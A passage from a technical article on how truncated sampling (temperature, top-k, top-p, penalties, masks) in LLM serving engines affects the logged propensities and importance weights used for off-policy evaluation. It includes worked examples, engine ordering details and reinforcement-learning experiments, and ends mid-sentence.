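Neither formula works at a temperature of zero. Serving software treats that setting as greedy decoding, so the most likely token has propensity 1 and the others have propensity 0. vLLM uses greedy decoding for every temperature below 0.00001.

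### How each method chooses the kept set

Hewitt, in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describes all truncation methods in this form. Only the choice of kept set differs:

| Method | Tokens it keeps |
|---|---|
| Top-k | The $k$ most probable tokens |
| Top-p | The most probable tokens, taken in order until their total reaches $p$ |
| Min-p | Every token at least $m$ times as probable as the likeliest one |
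| Epsilon | Every token with a probability above a fixed $\epsilon$ |
| Eta | Every token with a probability above $\min(\epsilon, \sqrt{\epsilon}\, e^{-H})$, where the entropy $H$ measures how spread out the distribution is |

Top-p includes the token that carries the total across the threshold. If $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the sorted probabilities, it keeps the first $r$ tokens, where $r$ is the smallest number satisfying

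$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} p_{(i)} \ge p$$

The kept mass is therefore at least $p$. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, stress that it is often much larger and varies across contexts, so an analyst cannot simply divide by $p$.

A single token can reach the threshold on its own. In Hewitt's example from GPT-2, the word "is" has more than 95% of the probability after "My name", so a threshold of 0.95 removes every alternative, including "was". The sampler probability of "is" is then exactly 1, and this step adds 0 to the sum of log-probabilities. Such steps are common. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) studied reinforcement learning on maths problems in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. In responses from their 9-billion-parameter model, the most likely token alone exceeded a threshold of 0.95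 at 60% of positions.

Top-k can keep more than $k$ tokens when logits tie. vLLM's PyTorch code for top-k removes only tokens whose logit is strictly below the $k$-th largest, so top-k 20 keeps 21 tokens if two tie for twentieth place. Models that compute logits in bfloat16 produce ties easily, because neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

### Penalties, biases and masks

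Operators can also add a constant, called a logit bias, to a token's logit before temperature and truncation. Adding 1 multiplies the token's probability relative to all the others by $e$, which would raise a probability of 0.10 to 0.23.

Three kinds of penalty discourage repetition. A frequency penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the number of times the token has already appeared in the response. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once the token has appeared at all. A repetition penalty $\theta$ changes the logit of every token that has appeared in the prompt or the response:

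$$z_v \leftarrow \begin{cases} z_v / \theta & \text{if } z_v > 0 \\ \theta\, z_v & \text{if } z_v \le 0 \end{cases}$$

All three depend on the text so far, so the analyst has to recompute them at every position from the logged token IDs.

The repetition penalty also requires the actual logits. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but can change which logits are positive, and therefore the penalty's effect. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, and a penalty of 1.25 applies to the first. Its logit falls to 1.6 and its probability from 0.731 to 0.646. Applying the same rule to the log-probabilities, −0.313 and −1.313, gives a probability of 0.715 instead.

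A mask sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity. Banned words and lists of allowed tokens work this way, and so does a minimum response length, which forbids the end token until the response is long enough. Grammar masks do the same for structured output such as JSON, forbidding every token that would break the format at that point.

A mask can remove far more probability than top-p does. If the grammar requires a brace or a quotation mark but the model puts 98% of its probability on an ordinary word, the permitted tokens share the remaining 2%. Renormalizing then makes their sampler probabilities 50 times their raw ones in a single step.

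### One step worked through

Suppose temperature is 1, top-p is 0.9, and the model gives five tokens raw probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The first three tokens total 0.85, which is below the threshold. The fourth brings the total to 0.95, so top-p keeps four tokens. Dividing their raw probabilities by the kept mass of 0.95 gives sampler probabilities of 0.526, 0.211, 0.158 and 0.105.

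With the temperature lowered to 0.7, software that applies temperature first raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales, which gives 0.630, 0.170, 0.113, 0.063 and 0.023. The first three now total 0.913, so top-p keeps only those three. If the software truncates first, it keeps the same four tokens as before and then applies the temperature to them.

| Raw probability | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 | Top-p 0.9, then temperature 0.7 |
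|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.526 | 0.690 | 0.645 |
| 0.20 | 0.211 | 0.186 | 0.174 |
| 0.15 | 0.158 | 0.124 | 0.116 |
| 0.10 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.065 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth token has propensity 0 if temperature is applied first and about 0.065 in the other order. If that token appears in a log, an analyst who assumes that temperature came first will compute a propensity of zero for a response that a user saw.

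The order also matters when the fourth token never appears. The probability of each of the other three tokens differs by 7% between the two orders, so the propensity of a response with 50 steps like this one would differ by a factor of 28.

Min-p also depends on whether temperature is applied first. With $m = 0.15$, it keeps four of these tokens at temperature 1 but three after a temperature of 0.7. Top-k keeps the same tokens in either order because temperature never changes their ranking.

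### The order that engines use

vLLM's documentation lists these steps:

1. Mask tokens outside any allowed list, then banned words.
2. Enforce the minimum length, then add logit biases.
3. Apply the repetition, frequency and presence penalties.
4. Divide by the temperature.
5. Apply min-p.
6. Apply top-k, then top-p.
7. Draw the token.

In the worked example, vLLM would therefore keep three tokens. Because biases come before penalties, a repetition penalty acts on the biased logit. A logit of 1 with a bias of 1 and a penalty of 1.25 becomes 2/1.25, or 1.6, whereas the opposite order would give 1.8.

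In a guide to sampling settings, Raschka also describes temperature before truncation as the common order, but warns that libraries differ. Hugging Face's Transformers library applies temperature before top-k and top-p. llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, has traditionally applied temperature last, as in the right-hand column of the table.

Engines also differ in how they combine top-k with top-p. vLLM applies top-p to the tokens that survive top-k, after rescaling them. The alternative is to apply both tests to the same distribution and keep the tokens that pass both. Take the five-token example at temperature 1, with top-k 3 and top-p 0.8:

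| Raw probability | Top-k first, then top-p | Both tests together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.714 | 0.588 |
| 0.20 | 0.286 | 0.235 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.176 |

When top-k is applied first, the three remaining tokens have rescaled probabilities of 0.588, 0.235 and 0.176. The first two total 0.824, which is above the top-p threshold of 0.8, so top-p drops the third. If top-p used the original probabilities instead, the first two would total only 0.7, so it would keep the third.

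FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines that vLLM and other engines call, supports both versions, as `top_k_first` (the default) and `joint`. Modular's documentation for its own serving software describes a sampling routine that applies the two tests jointly. vLLM's code for AMD chips passes both settings to another library in a single call, so analysts with logs from AMD hardware should check which version that library uses.

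The choice between `top_k_first` and `joint` can change for reasons unrelated to sampling quality. In December 2025, HirokenOvo (2025) proposed switching TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving engine, from `top_k_first` to `joint` because the default became very slow when a minimum length set some logits to minus infinity. Such a change alters the propensities of some responses even when the request's settings stay the same. The log should therefore include the engine's version as well as its settings.

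This version of `adjust` follows vLLM's order. The penalties need the earlier tokens, so it takes them as an extra argument:

```
function adjust(z, settings, prompt, response_so_far):
    z[v] = -infinity for every masked token v
    z = z + settings.bias
    for each distinct token v in prompt or response_so_far:
        if z[v] > 0: z[v] = z[v] / settings.repetition
        else:        z[v] = z[v] * settings.repetition
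    for each distinct token v in response_so_far:
        n = number of times v occurs in response_so_far
        z[v] = z[v] - n * settings.frequency - settings.presence
    z = z / settings.temperature
    if min-p is on:
        drop v if z[v] < max(z) + log(settings.min_p)
    if top-k is on:
        drop v if z[v] < the k-th largest value in z
    if top-p is on:
        p = softmax(z)
        drop v if the tokens ranked above it total at least settings.top_p
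    return z          # "drop" means set to -infinity
```

The top-p line keeps the token that crosses the threshold, because the tokens ranked above it fall short of $p$.

### What the log must contain

The simplest solution is to save each token's log-probability under the sampler when the software draws it. These values are enough to compute the denominator of the importance weight. However, many engines return a different value by default, and an existing log may not include the sampler's log-probabilities.

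If the log has raw log-probabilities, it needs a second number for each token. At temperature 1 with no penalties or biases, that number is the kept mass, measured under the raw distribution:

$$\log q_i = \log p_i - \log Z$$

For the first token in the worked example, this is −0.693 + 0.051 = −0.642, which corresponds to the correct probability of 0.526.

At any other temperature, the second number has to be the normaliser over the kept set:

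$$\log q_i = \frac{\log p_i}{T} - \log A, \qquad A = \sum_{j \in S} p_j^{1/T}$$

At temperatures other than 1, a token's raw probability and the kept mass (the total raw probability of the kept tokens) do not determine its sampler probability. Suppose top-k 3 keeps tokens with raw probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15 in one context, and 0.5, 0.33 and 0.02 in another. The kept mass is 0.85 in both, and at temperature 1 the first token has a sampler probability of 0.588 in both. At temperature 0.7, its sampler probability is 0.690 in the first context and 0.640 in the second. If the sampler applies penalties or biases, the generation log must include the chosen token's adjusted logit and the logarithm of $\sum_{j \in S} \exp(z_j/T)$.

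The engine has to compute these normalisers during sampling because they depend on tokens it did not sample. In a pull-request discussion about which log-probabilities vLLM should return, zhandaz (2025) pointed out that temperature, top-k and top-p all need the entire vocabulary. The engine could save all the logits instead, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and four bytes per logit, one 300-token response would take up 180 megabytes.

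Many services return the raw log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. When sampling uses top-k with k = 20, this list is enough to recompute the distribution at any temperature, even if top-p or min-p is also on, because top-k keeps these 20 tokens and the analyst can apply the remaining steps to them. The exceptions are ties for twentieth place and biases or penalties that move an unlisted token into the top 20.

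With top-p alone, the list may not cover the whole kept set. Suppose $p$ is 0.95, the temperature is 1, and the 20 listed tokens have a total probability of 0.90. The kept set then includes unlisted tokens, so its exact mass is unknown. But the mass must be between 0.95 and 0.95 plus the probability of the twentieth token, because the token that crosses the threshold cannot be more likely than the twentieth. If the twentieth token's probability is 0.004, the error at this step is at most about 0.4%.

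At other temperatures, top-p needs the tempered total of the whole vocabulary to locate its threshold. Below temperature 1, the list still gives a useful bound. If the unlisted tokens have a raw total of $R$ and the twentieth token has probability $p_{(20)}$, then

$$\sum_{\text{unlisted } j} p_j^{1/T} \le R\; p_{(20)}^{\,1/T - 1}$$

With $R = 0.03$, $p_{(20)} = 0.001$ and $T = 0.7$, the unlisted tokens add at most 0.0016. The corresponding sum over all five tokens in the worked example was 0.59, so an amount this small would rarely change which tokens top-p keeps. The bound fails above temperature 1 because tempering then increases the unlisted tokens' share.

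An analyst can also save the sampling settings and rebuild the set of kept tokens from rescored logits. The log must then contain the settings actually used, which may differ from those in the request. Wang, Steeves and Liu found an example in the reinforcement learning code of Megatron-LM, a training framework. As they read the code, the request omits top-k, and the serving endpoint fills it in from the model's configuration file, which sets it to 20 for Qwen3.

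The recomputed kept set also sometimes leaves out the token that was drawn. When Wang, Steeves and Liu recomputed the set in their training software, small numerical differences between that software and vLLM excluded the token vLLM had drawn about 0.06% of the time. If such tokens were spread evenly, about one 300-token response in six would contain at least one and get a propensity of zero. The study avoided this by always adding the drawn token to the recomputed set.

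The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a training program scores text that a serving engine generated. Wang, Steeves and Liu read the source code of 19 training programs. Thirteen divide the logits by the sampling temperature when they score a response, but 11 have no correction for truncation. Most of the programs sample without truncation by default, so the omission matters only if a user turns on top-k or top-p. An evaluation script built from one of these programs may also lack the correction.

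The numerator of the weight needs no stored normaliser, because scoring the logged response under the target model gives logits for the whole vocabulary.

### How much raw values cost

At temperature 1, a raw log-probability omits the term $-\log Z$. This term is never negative, so the errors at different steps cannot cancel. Over a response of $n$ tokens, the raw probability understates the propensity by a factor of

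$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{1}{Z_t}$$

where $Z_t$ is the kept mass at step $t$. If the kept mass is the same at every step, the factors are:

| Kept mass per step | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 23,000 |
| 0.97 | 9,300 | 1.7 × 10¹³ |

The middle row is realistic. Wang, Steeves and Liu measured a mean kept mass of 0.99 for a 2-billion-parameter model solving maths problems with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. The mean for a chatbot log could be higher or lower. Kept mass also varies between steps, which makes the factor somewhat larger for the same average. If four steps in five keep all the mass and the fifth keeps 0.95, the average is 0.99 but the factor over 300 tokens is 22.

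Dividing by raw logging probabilities makes importance weights too large by the same factor. Suppose every response has 300 tokens and a kept mass of 0.99 per step, and the target's probabilities are computed correctly. An approval rate of 0.60 would then be estimated at about 12. The self-normalised estimator would cancel the factor if every response shared it, but the factor depends on length. With the same kept mass per step, a 1,000-token response would be overweighted by a factor of about 1,100 relative to a 300-token response.

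Some of the error cancels if the analyst uses raw values for both policies. For a response that both policies can produce, the correct weight at temperature 1 is

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{raw}}(y \mid x)}{\mu_{\text{raw}}(y \mid x)} \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{Z_t^{\mu}}{Z_t^{\pi}}$$

where the superscripts show whose kept mass it is. The product is near 1 only if the two policies keep nearly the same mass along the whole response. With 0.99 for the logging policy and 0.985 for the target, the raw ratio is 4.6 times too small after 300 tokens. Raw values also give positive weight to responses that the target's truncation rules out.

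If the target samples without truncation, $Z_t^{\pi}$ is 1 and the correction at each step is the logging policy's kept mass. *When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this factor in a reinforcement learning method that samples only from tokens ranked highly by both a student model and a teacher model. This kept set can leave out some of the student's most likely tokens, but the formula still applies because it holds for any kept set.

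Temperature errors can go in either direction, as in Hydari and Iqbal's four-token example, so they can partly cancel over a response.

### Why rescaling whole responses gives a different answer

Serving software rescales the distribution at every step, which Kempton and Burrell call local normalisation. In principle, it could instead rescale once over whole responses, by deleting every response that contains a dropped token and dividing the probabilities of the rest by their total. Kempton and Burrell call this global normalisation.

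They illustrate the difference with two-word continuations of "The cat sat on" under top-k 2. At the first step, the model gives "a" a probability of 0.1 and "the" 0.3, and top-k drops everything else. After "a", the two surviving words have probabilities of 0.1 each. After "the", the two survivors have 0.6 and 0.2.

| Continuation | Raw probability | Rescaled at each step | Rescaled once |
|---|---|---|---|
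| "a fence" | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| "a" and the other surviving word | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| "the" and its likelier word | 0.18 | 0.563 | 0.692 |
| "the" and its less likely word | 0.06 | 0.188 | 0.231 |

Rescaling once divides every raw probability by the same total, 0.26. Rescaling at each step divides by the product of the probability masses kept along the path. For "a fence", this product is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which gives 0.01/0.08 = 0.125. For continuations that begin with "the", it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Step-by-step rescaling therefore gives more weight to paths on which truncation removed a lot of probability. The software draws one word at a time, so the propensity of "a fence" is 0.125.

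Temperature produces a similar gap. Suppose a response starts with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4), and A has two equally likely endings while B has only one. The three responses then have raw probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares and rescales the first-step probabilities, which lowers B's probability from 0.4 to 0.16/0.52, or 0.31. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole responses instead raises it from 0.4 to 0.16/0.34, or 0.47.

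Kempton and Burrell prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, step-by-step tempering converges on the greedy response, while whole-response tempering converges on the most probable response. In this example, greedy decoding starts with A, but the most probable response is B.

An analyst can accidentally temper whole responses instead of individual tokens by summing the raw log-probabilities and dividing the total by $T$, which omits the normaliser at every step. No constant can correct this error, because the normalisers depend on the preceding tokens and so vary between responses.

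Kempton and Burrell measured how much the path matters. They had Llama 2 7B continue the word "The" for 100 tokens and generated 1,000 pairs of continuations for each setting. For each pair, they compared the relative probability of the two texts under the two kinds of normalisation. They tuned the settings in each row below to do about the same amount of rescaling on average. The entries are the median factors by which the two methods disagreed:

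| Amount of rescaling | Top-k | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 5,600 ($k$ = 5) | 74 ($T$ = 0.91) | 11 ($p$ = 0.77) |
| Middle | 27 ($k$ = 50) | 11 ($T$ = 0.95) | 2.9 ($p$ = 0.88) |
| Least | 7.5 ($k$ = 150) | 1.6 ($T$ = 0.99) | 1.3 ($p$ = 0.96) |

For top-k and top-p, these factors are also the errors that result from using raw values to compare two logged responses to the same prompt. Both responses have 100 tokens, so the errors come entirely from differences in kept mass, and the self-normalised estimator cannot remove them. Top-p has the smallest errors because its kept mass always lies between $p$ and 1, while top-k can keep much less when probability is spread over many tokens.

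A chatbot would probably show smaller factors. A one-word prompt leaves the model very uncertain about the next token, and Kempton and Burrell expect less distortion from more confident models. However, chat responses often run well past 100 tokens, which gives the differences more steps to build up.

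## Responses the truncated sampler could never produce

Truncated sampling gives zero probability to any response that contains a token outside the kept set. If the target policy can produce such a response, the logging policy lacks the support that off-policy estimators need. How serious this is depends on which of the two policies truncates.

### Only the logging policy truncates

Suppose a company logged its assistant's responses under top-p and wants to know how users would rate a target policy that samples without truncation. The estimator's expected value in a given context is

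$$\sum_{y:\,\mu(y \mid x) > 0} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;=\; \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \sum_{y:\,\mu(y \mid x) = 0} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The last sum is the bias. Correct propensities cannot remove it, because the formula already assumes they are correct. The log contains no entries for the missing responses, so there is nothing to weight. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove this result in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* and point out that capping large weights does not help either, since capping reduces variance, not bias.

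Top-k 2 left four of Kempton and Burrell's two-word continuations of "The cat sat on", and their raw probabilities total 0.26. Suppose the target is the same model at temperature 1 without truncation, and users approve of continuations with "a" 90% of the time and those with "the" 50% of the time.

| Continuations | Logging probability | Target probability | Weight | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
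| Begin with "a" | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| Begin with "the" | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| All others | 0 | 0.74 | none | unknown |

The inverse propensity estimate converges to 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.138. The target's true approval rate could be anywhere from 0.138, if users dislike all the missing continuations, to 0.878, if they like them all.

The estimator always gives the lower figure here because a missing response adds zero to the sum, and zero is the score for disapproval. If the company instead scored approval as 0 and disapproval as −1, the same log would give −0.122, or an approval rate of 0.878. The choice of scores matters when a company picks the candidate with the best estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues describe two policies with true values of −0.1 and −0.7 on such a scale. If the logging policy cannot produce 60% of the worse policy's responses, the estimator may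 rank the worse policy higher, however large the log is.

The average weight shows how much is missing. Its expected value is

$$\sum_{y:\,\mu(y \mid x) > 0} \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \;=\; \sum_{y:\,\mu(y \mid x) > 0} \pi(y \mid x)$$

which is the probability that the target writes a whole response without leaving the logging policy's kept sets. In the example it is 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × 0.32 = 0.26. Sachdeva and colleagues call the remainder, here 0.74, the support divergence.

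When the target is the same model without truncation, each response's weight is the product of the kept masses at each step. With a kept mass of 0.99 at every step, that product is 0.049 after 300 tokens and about 0.00004 after 1,000. A true approval rate of 0.60 would be estimated as roughly 0.03 for 300-token responses.

The mean weight can be much larger than this at the same average kept mass of 0.99. Suppose the sampler keeps 0.999 of the mass at every step in half of the logged responses and 0.981 in the other half. The average is still 0.99, but over 1,000 tokens the mean weight is 0.18, and nearly all of it comes from the first, more predictable half.

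### Why the self-normalised estimate looks fine

The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights, so the missing probability cancels. In the example it gives 0.138/0.26 = 0.53, a plausible approval rate. Within a single context, it converges on the target's mean feedback over only the responses that stay inside the kept sets, which leaves out the other 74% of the target's probability.

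With many contexts, the estimate also gives more weight to contexts in which the target is likely to stay inside the kept sets. Suppose half of the users ask questions with 20-token answers and the other half ask questions with 500-token ones. Users approve of 90% of the short answers and 50% of the long ones, whether or not an answer leaves the kept sets, so the true rate is 0.70. With a kept mass of 0.99 per step, the weights are 0.82 for short answers and 0.0066 for long ones. The self-normalised estimate is 0.90 because 99% of the total weight is on the short answers. The average weight of 0.41 is the only sign of this bias, so an analyst should always report it with the estimate.

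### When the target truncates

A full softmax gives every token a positive probability, at least in exact arithmetic. If only the target truncates, the logging policy can therefore produce everything the target can, and the estimator is unbiased. It may still be useless, because any logged response containing a token that the target would have dropped gets a weight of zero. If the two policies share a model and the target keeps 0.99 of the probability at each step, about 490 of 10,000 logged responses will have nonzero weight at 300 tokens, each with a weight of about 20. At 1,000 tokens, the expected number is 0.4, so probably no response will have nonzero weight and the self-normalised estimate will be undefined.

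If both policies truncate, every token that the target can draw must also be in the logging policy's kept set. This holds when the two share a model and temperature and the target's truncation is stricter, such as a top-p of 0.9 evaluated on a log made with 0.95, but not when the target's truncation is looser. It also usually fails for two different models with identical settings, because they rank tokens differently. If the target puts 0.5% of its sampler probability at each step on tokens that the logging policy dropped, the logging policy could have produced only 22% of the target's 300-token responses and 0.7% of its 1,000-token responses. Banned words and grammar masks cause the same problem if only the logging policy used them.

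Comparing the two policies only on logged tokens understates the gap between them. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard identity that the total variation distance between two next-token distributions, $\pi$ and $\mu$, is half the average of $|\pi/\mu - 1|$ over tokens drawn from $\mu$. This holds only if $\mu$ can produce every token that $\pi$ can. If truncation keeps 0.95 of a model's probability mass, the distance between the truncated and untruncated models is 0.05. But every logged ratio is 0.95, so the formula gives 0.025.

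### Sampling without truncation

The cleanest remedy is to stop truncating when collecting the log. Yang and colleagues turned off top-p in their reinforcement learning experiments for this reason. Turning off truncation cannot fix an existing log, and users may notice the change in responses. At a kept mass of 0.99, an untruncated 1,000-token response would contain about ten tokens that truncation would have removed. In its report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) found top-p effective at preventing stray foreign-language words, which are typical of such tokens.

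A company could limit the harm by turning truncation off for a random share of its traffic. Agarwal and colleagues study a "balanced" estimator for logs from several policies. It divides the target policy's probability of each response by the average of the logging policies' propensities, weighted by how many responses each policy contributed. Each response therefore needs a nonzero probability under at least one logging policy, not under all of them. The analyst has to compute every logging policy's propensity for every response.

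Suppose 5% of the responses in a 10,000-response log were sampled without truncation, each response has 300 tokens, the kept mass is 0.99 at every token, and the target is again the model without truncation. About 475 of the 500 untruncated responses contain at least one token outside the kept sets, and each of these gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. The other 9,525 responses get weights of about 0.05. The estimate is now unbiased, and no weight exceeds 20. But the 475 responses account for 95% of the total weight, so the truncated responses add very little to the estimate.

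### Restricting the target to the logged kept sets

Another option is to change the target so that it can only choose tokens that the logging policy kept. Let $S_t$ be the logged kept set at step $t$. The restricted target's probability for the logged token is

$$\pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{j \in S_t} \pi(j \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In mask replay, the serving software stores the kept set at every step, and the scoring program sets the target's logits for all other tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. If the target has its own top-p setting, the program can then apply it to the remaining tokens. The logging policy gives nonzero probability to every response this restricted target can produce.

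The technique comes from reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, introduces it as "Keep Sampling Mask". Truncation gives the old policy a smaller set of possible actions than the new policy being trained, which breaks importance sampling and destabilises training. DeepSeek therefore saves the truncation masks from the old policy and applies them to the new one. Microsoft AI adopted the method for MAI-Thinking-1, with a top-p of 0.97. Without the masks, training could diverge within a few steps.

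The main practical drawback is storage. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a mask with one bit per token takes 19 kilobytes per step, or 5.6 megabytes for a 300-token response. A list of the kept token IDs is much smaller under top-k 20, at 80 bytes per step, but under top-p the list can contain thousands of tokens when the distribution is flat. Microsoft AI chose a top-p threshold of 0.97 partly because a higher one would have required transferring larger masks.

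Mask replay estimates how users would rate the new model if the old model vetoed some of its tokens at every step, whereas the original question was how they would rate the new model on its own. Nobody would normally deploy the combined system, because it has to run both models. Sachdeva and colleagues raise the same objection to restricted policies in general, and add that after several rounds of updating the model this way, the company would need all of its earlier models as well.

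The restriction matters most where the new model differs from the old one. Suppose that at some step the new model gives 70% to a token that the old sampler dropped, and 20% and 10% to two tokens that it kept. Mask replay raises those two to 67% and 33%. If the dropped token begins a better answer, the estimate leaves out the improvement. In the extreme case, the target is the logging model without truncation. The restricted target is then identical to the logging policy, so every weight is 1 and the estimate is the plain average over the log. In the cat example, the estimate is 0.60 regardless of what users would think of the missing 74%.

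The analyst can measure how much the restriction changes the target by adding up the target's probability over each logged kept set. *When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang et al.) proves that if a distribution is restricted to a set with total probability $Z$, the restricted distribution's KL divergence from the original is exactly $-\log Z$. If the target puts 0.99 on the logged kept set at each step, the total is about 3 nats over 300 tokens. That is a large divergence between distributions over whole responses, but the restricted target still differs from the real one at only about three tokens in 300. Users might not care about three tokens, but the analyst cannot test that assumption from the log.

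### Bounding the missing part

An analyst who wants to keep the original question can report a range. Let $D$ be the target's probability of leaving the logged kept sets, averaged over contexts, and let feedback lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. In a large log, the target's true value lies between

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}} + D\, r_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}} + D\, r_{\max}$$

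One minus the average weight estimates $D$. The range for the true rate is informative only for short responses. With a kept mass of 0.99 per token and an approval rate of 0.60 among the responses that the log can represent, the true rate is between 0.49 and 0.67 for 20-token responses, and between 0.03 and 0.98 for 300-token responses.

Sachdeva and colleagues also consider an estimator that adds, for each missing response, the target's probability of that response times a predicted rating. A language model has too many missing responses to list, but the analyst can draw samples from the target, rebuild the logging policy's kept sets along each one, and have a judge model rate the samples containing a token outside those sets. Any error in the judge's average rating affects the estimate in proportion to $D$. With 300-token responses and $D$ at 0.95, the estimate depends almost entirely on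 the judge's ratings.

It may be better not to evaluate some target policies at all. In experiments on learning new policies from logs, Sachdeva and colleagues found that considering only policies with a low support divergence worked particularly well.

### When a rebuilt kept set excludes the logged token

A kept set rebuilt from rescored logits can miss the drawn token when that token is close to the cutoff. Suppose top-p is 0.95 and the tokens ranked above the drawn token have a total probability of 0.9498 in the serving engine, so the engine keeps the drawn token. If rescoring shifts that total to 0.9502, the rebuilt set excludes the token and the response's computed propensity is zero. A near-tie for last place under top-k can have the same effect.

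Wang, Steeves and Liu found a miss rate of 0.06% of tokens. If misses were independent, 45% of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one. Misses probably cluster in passages where the model spreads probability over many tokens, which would reduce the share of responses affected.

Discarding these responses would bias the log towards short, predictable answers. Wang, Steeves and Liu instead add the drawn token to the rebuilt set. This is safe for the denominator because the logging policy must have kept that token in order to draw it, and in the top-p example it restores the engine's set exactly. The analyst should first count how often the drawn token is missing from the rebuilt set, since a rate far above 0.06% suggests that the recorded settings are wrong. The fix does not work for the numerator, because adding every logged token to the target's kept set would give positive weight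 to responses that the target cannot produce.

### What training experiments show

The best measurements of how truncation affects importance ratios come from reinforcement learning. Wang, Steeves and Liu trained Qwen3.5-2B on maths problems. At each step, the model wrote eight responses to each of 16 problems. Training then raised the probability of responses that scored above the average for their problem and lowered the probability of the rest. vLLM sampled the responses with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, but the training program computed their probabilities under the full distribution.

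They tracked the model's entropy, which measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are, under two rules for responses that hit the length limit. Leaving those responses out of the update lowered entropy by 0.0094 nats per step, while counting them as failures raised it by 0.0119. The difference of 0.0213 is almost entirely an effect of truncation, as it nearly vanished when they sampled from the full distribution. They then tested corrections in 15-step runs:

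| Sampling and scoring | Difference between the rules |
|---|---|
| Truncated, scored under the full distribution | 100% |
| Truncated, with exact token-level importance ratios | 98% |
| Truncated, scored over the rebuilt kept set | −4% |
| Not truncated | −3% |

(A negative figure means that the small remaining difference pointed the other way.)

The ratios fail because each one equals the kept mass at that step, about 0.99, so multiplying an update by it changes the update very little. Rescaling the probabilities over the kept set works because the training program then scores the tokens under the distribution that produced them.

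In longer runs, leaving the mismatch uncorrected lowered accuracy. When the 2-billion-parameter model was trained without correction, with over-length responses counted as failures, its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 46% to zero in 50 steps. With rescaling over the kept set, it reached 69% after 100 steps. A 9-billion-parameter model started from a checkpoint with 78.7% accuracy. After ten training steps, its accuracy was 75.3% without correction and 84.2% with rescaling, close to the 84.0% it reached without truncation. Part of that gain may be recovery, since the checkpoint came from an uncorrected run. The effect varies by model. The difference in entropy was only about an eighth as large for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

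None of these experiments estimated how users would rate a model, but the same algebra applies to evaluation, where a ratio computed on kept tokens contains no information about the dropped ones. In training, the harm comes from small shifts in the same direction accumulating over many updates, whereas in evaluation it comes from multiplying the ratios along each response. A factor of 0.99 hardly matters for one token but becomes 0.049 over 300 tokens.

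The success of rescaling in reinforcement learning carries over even less to evaluating a different model. In *Sampler Replay*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning should aim to improve the sampler, because people will use the sampler. On that view, training the model within its own kept sets loses nothing. The two policies in training are also only a few updates apart, so their kept sets are nearly the same. Neither point applies to a company evaluating a different model, and the old model's kept sets may exclude much of what the new one would write.

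### How common the corrections are

Eight of the 19 training programs that Wang, Steeves and Liu surveyed deal with truncation, in several ways:

| Approach | Programs |
|---|---|
| Mask replay, automatic | TRL's asynchronous trainer, slime (top-p only), prime-rl |
| Mask replay, off by default | SkyRL |
| Rebuilt kept sets, automatic | NeMo-RL (not for min-p) |
| Rebuilt kept sets, off by default | Unsloth |
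| An equivalent correction to the training update, off by default | verl |
| Refuses truncated sampling | torchtitan |

The four programs with mask replay already have code for storing kept sets, which a company could adapt for its chat logs. Of the 11 without a correction, ROLL is the riskiest to copy from, because by default it samples with temperature 0.95, top-p 0.7 and top-k 50, and it corrects for none of them.

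The survey also covers 123 technical reports and published training recipes. Wang, Steeves and Liu excluded 18 from their count because they had picked those specifically from programs that truncate by default. Of the remaining 105, 50 do not disclose how they sampled during training, including most reports on large models. Of the other 55, 46 sampled without truncation and scored at the same temperature, two truncated and corrected for it, and seven had an uncorrected mismatch, five from truncation and two from temperature.

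## What the log-probabilities returned by serving software mean

All these corrections start from token log-probabilities, which usually come from a response field called `logprobs`. This field can hold raw log-probabilities, sampler log-probabilities, something in between, or logits, depending on the software, its version and how the operator started the server.

### vLLM's four modes

vLLM has a startup flag, `--logprobs-mode`, with four settings. Raw values come straight from the model's output. Processed values come after every adjustment, including temperature, top-k and top-p. Either kind can be logits or log-probabilities.

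Take Hydari and Iqbal's four logits again: 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose the server samples with temperature 0.5 and top-k 2, and draws the runner-up. The field then holds one of these numbers:

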